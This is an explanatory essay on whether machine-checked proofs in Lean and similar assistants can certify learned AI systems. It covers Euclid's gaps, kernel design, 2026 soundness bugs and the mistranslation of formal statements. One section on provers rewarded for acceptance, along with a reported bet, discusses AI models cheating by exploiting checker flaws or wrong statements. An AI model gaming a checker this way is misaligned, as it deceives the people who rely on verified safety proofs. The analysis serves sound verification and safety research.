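# Can machine-checked proof certify the safety of learned AI systems?

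## Axiomatic proof, from Euclid to the proof assistant

Axiomatic proof is far older than the computer. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, with every step explicit enough for a computer program to check. Mathematicians use such proofs to settle whether a theorem is correct. Engineers use them to show that a program behaves as intended on every possible input, which testing alone can rarely do. Some AI safety researchers hope to get the same assurance for neural networks, programs whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written line by line.

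Euclid, who worked in Alexandria around 300 BCE, arranged most of the geometry and number theory of his time into a single order of deduction in the thirteen books of his *Elements*. The University of Pittsburgh's *Definitions, Postulates, Axioms and Propositions of Euclid's Elements, Book I* lists 23 definitions, five postulates and five common notions at the start of Book I. The postulates are assumptions about geometry, such as that one can draw a straight line from any point to any other. The common notions are assumptions about quantities in general, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Modern writers call both kinds axioms, which are statements accepted without proof and used to derive others. Book I then proves 48 propositions in a fixed order, and each proof may use only the definitions, the axioms and earlier propositions.

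### The first proposition and its gap

Proposition I.1 is the construction of an equilateral triangle on a given line segment AB. Here is the argument, with the justifications that editors traditionally print in the margin, as in Clark University's *Proposition 1*.

1. Draw the circle with centre A that passes through B, and the circle with centre B that passes through A (Postulate 3).
2. From the point C where the circles cut each other, draw the straight lines CA and CB (Postulate 1).
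3. AC equals AB, because both are radii of the first circle. BC equals BA, because both are radii of the second (Definition 15, of a circle).
4. AC and BC both equal AB, so they equal each other (Common Notion 1).
5. All three sides are equal, so the triangle is equilateral (Definition 20).

Step 2 has a gap because no postulate guarantees that point C exists. Only the fifth, the parallel postulate, yields a new point of intersection, and it concerns straight lines. The reader gets C from the diagram, where the circles visibly cross.

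This can look like pedantry, since everybody can see that the circles meet. But there is a way to test whether the missing step matters, which is to look for a world in which the postulates hold and the circles do not meet. Ohio State University's *A Rational World?*, a set of exercises for students, supplies one: the plane that contains only points whose coordinates are fractions of whole numbers. Lines behave normally there. Two points fix a line, and two lines that are not parallel meet. Circles exist too, with infinitely many points on them. Now put A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0). A point (x, y) on both circles must satisfy

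x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 1/2, so y² = 3/4 and y = ±√3/2. Since √3 is irrational, neither point is in this plane, and the circles pass through each other without sharing a point.

A different construction would not help either, because the rational plane contains no equilateral triangles. A triangle whose corners have rational coordinates has a rational area. If it were equilateral with side s, s² would also be rational, so its area, (√3/4)s², would be irrational. Euclid's five postulates, as he worded them, are true in the rational plane, but his first proposition is false there, so it cannot be proved from those postulates without a further assumption.

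Readers took some eighteen centuries to notice this gap. According to De Risi (2021), in *Gapless Lines and Gapless Proofs*, no ancient thinker treated the existence of C as a problem, and Oronce Fine was the first to add an axiom for it, in 1532. The Epicurean philosopher Zeno of Sidon did attack the proof, but for a different reason, which was that Euclid had not ruled out that CA and CB merge into one line before they reach C. De Risi also cautions against reading modern standards back into the text, because Greek geometers drew some inferences from the diagram itself and would not have thought of continuity as the issue. That caution seems fair to Euclid, and it also shows how an assumption can stay hidden as long as every reader of the proof shares it.

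### Closing the gap

One way to repair I.1 is to add a specific axiom that two circles meet if one has a point inside the other and a point outside it. The other is to add a general axiom that lines have no gaps, and to derive from it that the circles meet.

David Hilbert took the second way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* describes his 1899 lecture on the foundations of geometry as a watershed in modern mathematics and logic. The book that grew out of it, Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry* (1968, in English), starts from three sets of objects, called points, lines and planes, without describing what they are. Euclid had described a point as "that which has no part", but never used the description in a proof. In Hilbert's system, words such as "between" and "congruent" mean only what the axioms specify. The axioms come in five groups: incidence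 (which points lie on which lines), order, congruence, parallels and continuity. The continuity group contains Archimedes' axiom and the completeness axiom. Under Archimedes' axiom, enough copies of any segment, laid end to end, will extend past the end of any other. Under the completeness axiom, one cannot add further points to a line while preserving its order, its congruences and Archimedes' axiom. This excludes a line with only fractional points, because one can add more points to it while preserving all three. Hilbert notes that the completeness axiom makes the geometry identical to ordinary geometry with real-number coordinates. In the closely related version that uses Richard Dedekind's continuity axiom, one can prove that the circles meet, according to the University of Kentucky's *Hilbert's Axioms for Euclidean Plane Geometry*.

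Hilbert wanted a good set of axioms for geometry, and his proofs are not Euclid's. In *Proof-checking Euclid*, Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk (2017) wanted to stay as close to Euclid's proofs as they could and have a computer check the result. They added the circle–circle axiom, then found a second gap in I.1. Three points on one line do not make a triangle, and Euclid had not ruled this out for A, B and C. To close the gap, they first had to prove that a part of a segment is never equal to the whole.

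Some of Euclid's errors were more serious. In I.9 he bisects an angle by marking off equal lengths on its two sides, building an equilateral triangle on the line between the marks, and joining the triangle's new corner to the corner of the angle. But the two corners might be the same point, in which case there is no line to draw. Beeson and colleagues call the proof "fatally flawed" and replace it with one that relies on a construction from 1965. Their version has 235 theorems where Euclid has 48 propositions, and they had to prove the early ones in a different order. They checked all the proofs in two proof assistants, HOL Light and Coq (since renamed Rocq). Although some of Euclid's proofs had failed, all 48 of his statements turned out to be provable, so a gap in a proof doesn't mean the theorem is false.

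Later versions use the proof assistant Lean. *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares its treatment of I.1 with an earlier one in which the person writing the proof must explicitly argue that the two circles intersect. The newer treatment leaves such inferences from the diagram to an automatic solver. It uses a set of rules from *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2008), which were devised to model how Euclid reasons. In the most recent work, AI agents write most of the formal proofs. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents running on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 translated Euclid's arguments from Books I to III into Lean sentence by sentence, and human experts checked the translation. The translation marks 52 gaps. In 33 of them, a step relied on an assumption that the automatic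 tools could not derive from what came before. Two were wrong cross-references in the English edition, one of which cites the bisection of an angle where the text bisects a line.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people or other programs write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, so that no step depends on a diagram. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the best known. The essential part of a proof assistant is its kernel, a comparatively small piece of code that accepts or rejects each proof.

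In Lean, a statement is a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, illustrates this with the statement that 3 is odd. By definition, a number n is odd if there is a k with n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd is therefore a pair consisting of a number k and a proof that 3 = 2k + 1. Lean accepts a proof with k = 1 but rejects one with k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

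A slightly longer example proves that "p and q" implies "q and p" for any two statements p and q. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

```lean
theorem conj_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces p and q as arbitrary statements (`Prop` is short for proposition), and gives the statement to prove after the colon. The word `by` marks the start of a list of instructions, called tactics. The tactic `intro h` assumes that p ∧ q holds and names the assumed proof h, which leaves q ∧ p to prove. Then `constructor` splits that goal into two, first q and then p. A proof of p ∧ q consists of a proof of p and a proof of q, so `h.right` is a proof of q, and `exact h.right` uses it to prove the first goal. The last line proves p in the same way, using `h.left`. If both lines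 used `h.left`, Lean would report an error at the first, where the goal is q but `h.left` is a proof of p.

The tactics are only a way of building something. What Lean keeps at the end is a proof object, or proof term:

```lean
fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

This small function takes any proof h of p ∧ q and returns a pair with its halves swapped, which is a proof of q ∧ p. The kernel checks that this term has the type the statement requires. How the term was produced doesn't affect the check, so a bad term fails whether it came from a tactic that ran a long search, called an outside solver or contained a bug, or from a language model's guess.

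This division of labour is the reason AI-written proofs can be trustworthy even when the AI is not. Mao and colleagues show three Lean proofs of Proposition I.6, on triangles with two equal angles. One follows Euclid's argument by contradiction line by line, and another proves the result in a single step by reflecting the triangle onto itself. Lean accepts both, so a checked proof establishes that the formal statement follows, but not that the reasoning resembles what anyone had in mind.

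An older design, from Robin Milner's system LCF, separates the search for a proof from the check without using proof objects. Paulson explains and defends this design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Milner created the programming language ML to define an abstract type, a kind of value that only a fixed set of functions can produce. In his design, "theorem" is such a type and the functions are the rules of inference. The rest of the system can call those functions in any order but has no other way to make a theorem.

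Five functions can prove that p ∧ q implies q ∧ p. The first takes the statement p ∧ q and returns the theorem "from p ∧ q follows p ∧ q". The next two extract the halves, giving "from p ∧ q follows q" and "from p ∧ q follows p". The fourth joins these into "from p ∧ q follows q ∧ p", and the fifth moves the assumption into the statement, which completes the proof. The result of each step is a theorem, and the system can discard the steps before it, because the existence of a value of the theorem type guarantees that the theorem was proved. HOL Light and Isabelle descend from this design.

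Experts disagree about which is better. De Moura stresses that anyone can export a Lean proof and check it again with their own kernel. Paulson, who helped to build Isabelle, considers stored proofs a needless burden. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and in July 2026 a false proof got past both Lean's kernel, which had a bug, and a second checker. He also objects to how much some kernels contain. Set theory and simple type theory start from a few principles, and their users construct recursive functions and data structures from those, outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has more built in. These objections are separate, since a system with a very small kernel could also store its proofs for others to check.

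### What a theorem depends on

In either design, the kernel establishes that a conclusion follows from certain axioms and definitions, so a theorem is conditional on them. Proposition I.32, that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, depends on the parallel postulate. Hyperbolic geometry denies that postulate, and the sum there is always smaller. Eugenio Beltrami showed in 1868 that this geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. Rays of light that bend around a massive cluster of galaxies can form a triangle in which the sum is slightly larger. I.32 is still a theorem, but astronomers cannot apply it to those rays because the rays do not satisfy its axioms.

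Definitions matter as much, and are harder to check because the words look familiar. Beeson and colleagues point out that Euclid has no axiom confining Book I to a plane. A "circle", defined as all the points at a given distance from a centre, is therefore a sphere, and a given segment has infinitely many equilateral triangles on it. A reader who pictures a flat circle when reading a formal theorem about these "circles" has misread the theorem, and the kernel cannot detect the mistake.

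The same goes for theorems about software. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and proved that, for every compression level and any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), compressing and then decompressing the data gives back the original. A formal statement of a property that a system should satisfy, like this one, is called a specification. This specification is strong because it covers more inputs than anyone could test. But the theorem doesn't cover larger files, and it applies to the Lean translation, not the original C code. It also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would satisfy the specification too.

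### A neural network as a mathematical object

The same kind of theorem can be proved about a neural network, because a trained network is a function. It consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and another number called a bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, and the network computes its outputs from its inputs by arithmetic.

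Here is a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x)
y = h₁ + h₂

If x is 0.9, then h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0 and y is 0.8. If x is 0.2, then h₁ is 0, h₂ is 0.6 and y is 0.6. A large language model has billions of weights instead of four and uses some other kinds of operation, but it is also a definite function from numbers to numbers.

We can state a property of all this network's inputs by putting "for every x" in front of a claim about y. One such specification is that for every real number x from 0 to 1, y is at most 1. There are infinitely many such x, so nobody can try them all, but a proof needs only two cases. If x is at least 1/2, then h₂ is 0 and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is less than 1/2, then h₁ is 0 and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. A different specification, that y is greater than 0 for every x from 0 to 1, is false,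 but only at x = 1/2, where both neurons output zero. A tester who drew a million values at random would almost certainly miss it.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification of a given network. A verifier, or any other proof checker, is sound if it never accepts a false statement. A verifier is complete if it can prove every true statement of the kind it handles. Suppose a verifier bounds each neuron of the small network separately. It finds that h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1, and correctly concludes that y is at most 2. A verifier that reasons only in this way is sound. But it is incomplete, because it cannot confirm that y is at most 1, though this is true. Separate bounds don't capture the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never positive together. Of the two properties, soundness is the indispensable one for safety, but it is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that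 never accepted anything would be sound.

So a proof assistant could put the bound on y beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose x is a sensor reading, y is a command to a motor, and the motor breaks if y goes above 1. The theorem then protects the motor, provided that the sensor never delivers an x outside the range, the computer's rounded arithmetic stays close enough to the formula, and whoever chose the limit of 1 understood the motor. For a network that recognises pedestrians in camera images, the difficulty starts earlier, because somebody would have to define in terms of pixel brightness what counts as an image of a pedestrian. Engineers train networks for this task largely because nobody can write that definition down. Since a person must write down a property before a machine can check a proof of it, it is unclear what such a proof is worth for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

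## How far a machine-checked proof can be trusted

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, the reader no longer has to trust the person or program that wrote it, only everything that took part in the check, which engineers call the trusted base. This includes the axioms, the kernel, the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a running program, the runtime (code that manages memory and arithmetic as the program runs) and the hardware. It also includes the definitions in the theorem's statement, but a mistake in those causes a different problem, since the kernel can then accept a true theorem that doesn't express what its author meant, rather than a false theorem.

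### The parts of the trusted base

The axioms are the easiest part to inspect, because a Lean command lists the ones behind any theorem. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. An author can add others, including false ones, so the list is worth reading. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat server, accepted that an extra axiom might stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but warned that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

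Even the standard axioms could in principle contradict one another, and then every statement would have a proof, since anything follows from a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with a definite list of axioms and enough strength for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A consistency proof for Lean must therefore assume something that cannot be proved in Lean. The logician Mario Carneiro gave such a proof, showing that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory is still consistent after adding the assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. Nobody has found a contradiction in that extended theory, so the logic itself is probably not the practical danger.

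The programs that implement the logic are a bigger worry, and the kernel is only one of them. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it could count about 4.3 billion references. Forcing it past that limit could make the runtime free memory still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this could lead to a proof of a false statement, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). The same release stopped using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large integers, because their bugs could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases.

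Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean marking a nonsensical proof of that theorem as checked. The flaw was again outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts substrings. *Who watches the watchers* describes a buffer overflow, an access to memory beyond the space set aside for it, in the Lean runtime underneath a verified program. The program's theorems could not rule it out because they did not cover the runtime.

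Rocq has the same weakness. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a discussion on Rocq's forum, one respondent explained that a buggy tactic is harmless as long as it doesn't corrupt memory. But a user can corrupt Rocq's memory, and the respondent was not sure how to prevent it.

A proof checker also depends on the hardware it runs on. Coopersmith (2026) reminded a security mailing list that formal proofs had been no defence against Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, because the chips "did things differently than our models of them assumed". Those flaws leak secrets from running programs, which is bad for a verified operating system but doesn't make a proof checker accept a false proof. Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, comes closer to doing that. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness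 bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one co-author's conjecture that an innocent-looking tactic could corrupt memory through a side effect of this kind.

### The false disproof of July 2026

The Collatz procedure takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that the procedure eventually reaches 1 from every starting number.

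On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the verified proof checker Candle, published a disproof in Lean that he had produced with AI help. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Brossard (2026) points out in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that Lean also reported that the disproof used no axioms, so the usual inspection gave no warning.

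The disproof used a bug in the kernel to derive a contradiction, from which Kumar could just as easily have proved the conjecture. De Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define new types of data, and some definitions nest one type inside another. For these, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary definition, which in certain cases left out part of the original. The kernel never checked the missing part. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this because the front end, which translates source code for the kernel, did check that part. The disproof bypassed the front end through metaprogramming. A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean processes the file, and that code can pass a definition directly to the kernel.

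De Moura rejects the idea of forbidding that. The design already treats everything outside the kernel as untrustworthy, and an attacker has other ways to get a bad definition to the kernel, so the kernel has to reject it on its own.

nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped. But it had an unrelated bug, also a missing check, and the disproof placed in the skipped part an expression that this second bug let through. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a corrected version came out a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so Kumar's disproof passed only an outdated nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

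On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof, and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a patched release the same day. It advised anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. That made it easier to fix, but until the fix it made no difference to someone relying on an accepted proof.

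### The bugs that followed

Rocq, another proof assistant, has had such bugs too. Researchers using AI found seven in its kernel in March 2026, as Tristan Stérin recounts in *In search of falsehood*. Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for another bug in Lean's kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

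Hulin's bug was less serious because it required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel, where such code already has more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. For proofs that may have been written to deceive, Lean's developers recommend Comparator. It runs the untrusted files in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, checks that its statement matches a trusted copy, and then has a kernel check the proof. Comparator prevented Hulin's bug from being exploited, but not Kumar's.

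After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI examined the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, some only precautions. It identifies two soundness bugs, including the Collatz one, that affected proof checking through Comparator. Later in August, Selsam reported three more ways to prove `False`, found with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean team published a second postmortem on 24 August.

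One of the three was the overflowing reference counter. Another was in how the kernel stored the results of its equality test. That test is deliberately incomplete, so it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c without being able to confirm that a equals c. But the kernel grouped together expressions it had found equal, so after the first two confirmations it would also accept that a equals c. The result depended on the order of the checks, and a crafted input could turn that inconsistency into a contradiction. The last was in a test of whether an expression is a statement. When the test got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as not being a statement instead of rejecting the proof.

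| Fault in the official kernel or runtime | Patched release | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested definition (Collatz) | 28 July | Yes, in an outdated version with its own bug |
| Equality answers that depended on the order of questions | 21 August | No |
| Stuck test treated as a "no" | 21 August | Yes |
| Overflowing reference counter | 21 August | No |

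### Does a second checker help?

Two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson wrote that he doubted independent checkers catch what a kernel misses. He compared storing proofs for them to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it won't start either. De Moura replied that independent checking had worked reasonably well. The disproof got through only because two programs had different bugs, he said, and nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam had found by 1 August.

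Three weeks later, the stuck test let one false proof through both programs, apparently because both contained the same mistake. De Moura's argument is weaker when programmers make the same mistakes, as people implementing the same complicated rules sometimes will. Shared mistakes are more likely when one program copies code from another. lean4lean, a checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, had the Collatz bug because he had ported that part from the official kernel, though the Lean team believes lean4lean did not have the stuck-test bug.

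On balance, the summer's evidence favours de Moura on the narrow question. nanoda rejected several false proofs that the official kernel accepted, although all of them were deliberate attacks on the kernel and nobody had relied on any of the results. Paulson has the stronger case on a separate point, that kernels should contain less. The Collatz bug was in the handling of nested types, and several older Rocq bugs were in the handling of recursive functions. HOL Light and Isabelle keep both features outside the kernel. Paulson doesn't claim that either system is immune to soundness bugs, and notes that Isabelle has had some. A smaller kernel also wouldn't have helped with the reference counter bug.

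### Kernels with proofs of their own

Another remedy is to prove that the kernel is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced two kernels with such proofs in October. The first, con-leche, is written in Lean. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean development team. The proof establishes that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory in which all of it is true. No interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`.

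That theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent, an assumption Gödel's result would lead one to expect. It covers only con-leche's source code, so the compiler, the runtime and the large-integer library must still be trusted. To reduce that dependence, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof would be unlikely to pass both checkers.

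Relying on con-leche is also circular, because the official kernel checked the proof of con-leche's consistency, and bugs in the official kernel were a reason for wanting con-leche. This is less worrying than it looks, since other programs can check the same files. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares Lean checkers, uses con-leche's development as one of its tests, and both nanoda and lean4lean accept it. In late November the site was running 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, while con-leche and con-ron rejected 94 and declined to process the other three. These tests cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of.

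A single command in Lean 4.35.0 runs a proof through the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Carneiro's project also aims to prove lean4lean correct, and de Moura expects that work to finish within a few months.

### Proofs from an author rewarded for acceptance

If a proof's author is honest, the risk remaining after such a recheck is very small. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that the three August faults all needed a deliberately constructed input. Kernel bugs are also unusually easy to recover from, because one fix serves every user and rerunning old proofs on the corrected kernel exposes any that depended on the bug. Rerunning a proof cannot expose a badly chosen safety property or a wrong assumption about the physical world, and these seem to me much larger risks for a learned system.

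If reinforcement learning rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, a valid proof earns the same reward as one that exploits a flaw in the trusted base. Suppose a company asks such a model to prove that a network satisfies a specification, and the network doesn't satisfy it. No valid proof exists, so only an exploit can earn the reward. The incentive to exploit the trusted base is therefore strongest when the system is unsafe. In December 2025 Rute described AI exploitation of Lean's quirks as rare, but by the following August Brossard was quoting de Moura's comment that "this is going to keep happening," made about the Collatz bug.

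*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between its authors, who sign as Max and Thomas, on how hard flawed AI-generated proofs will be to detect. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who discuss it need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. He argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and wonders whether some of the bugs OpenAI reported first surfaced through such cheating. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more cheating but thinks experts will catch it quickly. Exploits tend to be brittle. For instance, writing out the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code produces an error at once.

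Thomas is least confident about a small exploit inside a very large proof, and AI-written proofs are becoming very large. De Moura mentions a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with over 13 million lines and another project with more than 50 million, and he concedes that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to that size. Max can also win without any bug in Lean, since the bet covers a proof whose formal statement is subtly wrong. He may be more likely to win this way, because all five kernels would correctly accept such a proof.

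## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement, so it will accept a valid proof even if the statement is not the one that was intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. With the names changed, the faulty version is:

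```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is the set of natural numbers. Lean accepts this definition, and someone reading quickly probably would too. But in Lean ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

This mistake is fairly safe because it makes the statement false. Kernel bugs aside, nobody could prove it, and the failed attempt would lead the author to recheck the definition. Suppose the author then adds the condition that x is positive, but types `x < 0` instead of `x > 0`. No natural number is less than 0, so the new statement applies to nothing and is vacuously true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. Trying to prove a statement tends to expose it if it is too strong, but a statement that is too weak is only easier to prove.

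A misleading definition can hide the weakness of a formal statement. A contributor to the Lean community's chat server defined `GoldbachConjecture` as the statement 1 + 1 = 2 and proved it immediately. The real conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is much harder to prove, but Lean doesn't check whether a definition matches its name. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes the instructions its researchers gave to an AI writing Lean. The researchers call wrong or trivially true statements the "#1 failure mode" and forbid several ways of producing them, such as building the conclusion into a definition. They tell the AI to leave a faithful statement unproved rather than prove an unfaithful one.

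### How much there is to read

Anyone who knows Lean can find the mistake in the two-line Fermat statement. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, does not yet contain, so a reader must check those definitions too. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof of the conjecture.

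The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The statement's file imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which around 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

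The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, but poor evidence that the list contains no extra ones. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing, the statement would be false, and the proof should have failed. But if a definition were too loose and let in extra groups, the statement would still be true and would be easier to prove.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt to prove the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader may wrongly assume that a theorem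 has been checked because it comes with Lean code.

### When the written argument and the Lean proof differ

Much of this code comes from autoformalisation, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks called autoformalisation. In the easier task, somebody has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and the AI uses a written proof as a guide to produce one that Lean accepts. In the harder task, the AI must translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments. An AI can succeed at the easier task even if the written proof is wrong.

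ChatGPT was given the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, together with an incorrect proof. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

Their main example is the proof, announced by OpenAI in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One step solves an equation Nφ = F, where F is a periodic function of two variables and N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The written proof bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first m + 5.

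The difference comes from how each proof makes a sum finite. Both proofs expand F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the sizes of the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives of φ uses up m of those powers of |k|, and undoing N uses up one more, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, those terms have a finite sum. The Lean proof works with 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative of F. Its bound is therefore weaker and can't confirm the paper's bound. In a second example, about the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof uses a different argument and its bound contains an extra quantity.

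None of this casts doubt on the theorem that Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also see little doubt about the result, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The mismatch is a loss to a mathematician who wants to learn from the argument. It matters much less to an engineer who only needs to know that a motor command stays below its limit, provided the theorem is stated correctly.

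### A limit on perfect translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can do the harder task perfectly. Suppose a textbook picks a polynomial with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x₉. It defines m as the smallest natural number n for which no natural numbers x₁, …, x₉ make the polynomial zero. It then defines r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if every n has such x₁, …, x₉, then m doesn't exist and r is undefined, so a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

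The translator would therefore need to decide, for every polynomial on the list, whether m exists. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that, for any computer program, some polynomial on the list gives a solvable equation for exactly those n on which the program halts. For that polynomial, m exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding this is strictly harder than deciding whether a program stops on a given input. The latter is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve in general. Definitions with more alternations of "for all" and "there exists" make the problem harder still, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues describe this as an infinite Solvability Complexity Index, a measure of how many successive limits an algorithm would need to take.

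Lean does not always reject the bad cases. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so m doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes m equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

Default values of this kind are common. *The concept of definition* (Paulson, 2025) defends the convention that x/0 = 0. This convention lets users apply many identities without first proving that a divisor isn't zero, and it cannot introduce a contradiction. But it can mislead a reader. For example, a specification that failures divided by trials must be at most 0.01 would hold for a system with no trials, because 0/0 = 0.

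The impossibility theorem assumes a translator that answers for every text in an infinite family and is never wrong. It does not apply to a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", or to one that leaves the existence of m as a marked gap for a person to fill. The theorem is a worst-case limit and gives no estimate of how often an AI mistranslates ordinary text.

In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations, with other AIs doing most of the checking that the declarations matched the textbooks' meaning. For one book, Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at that book and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error.

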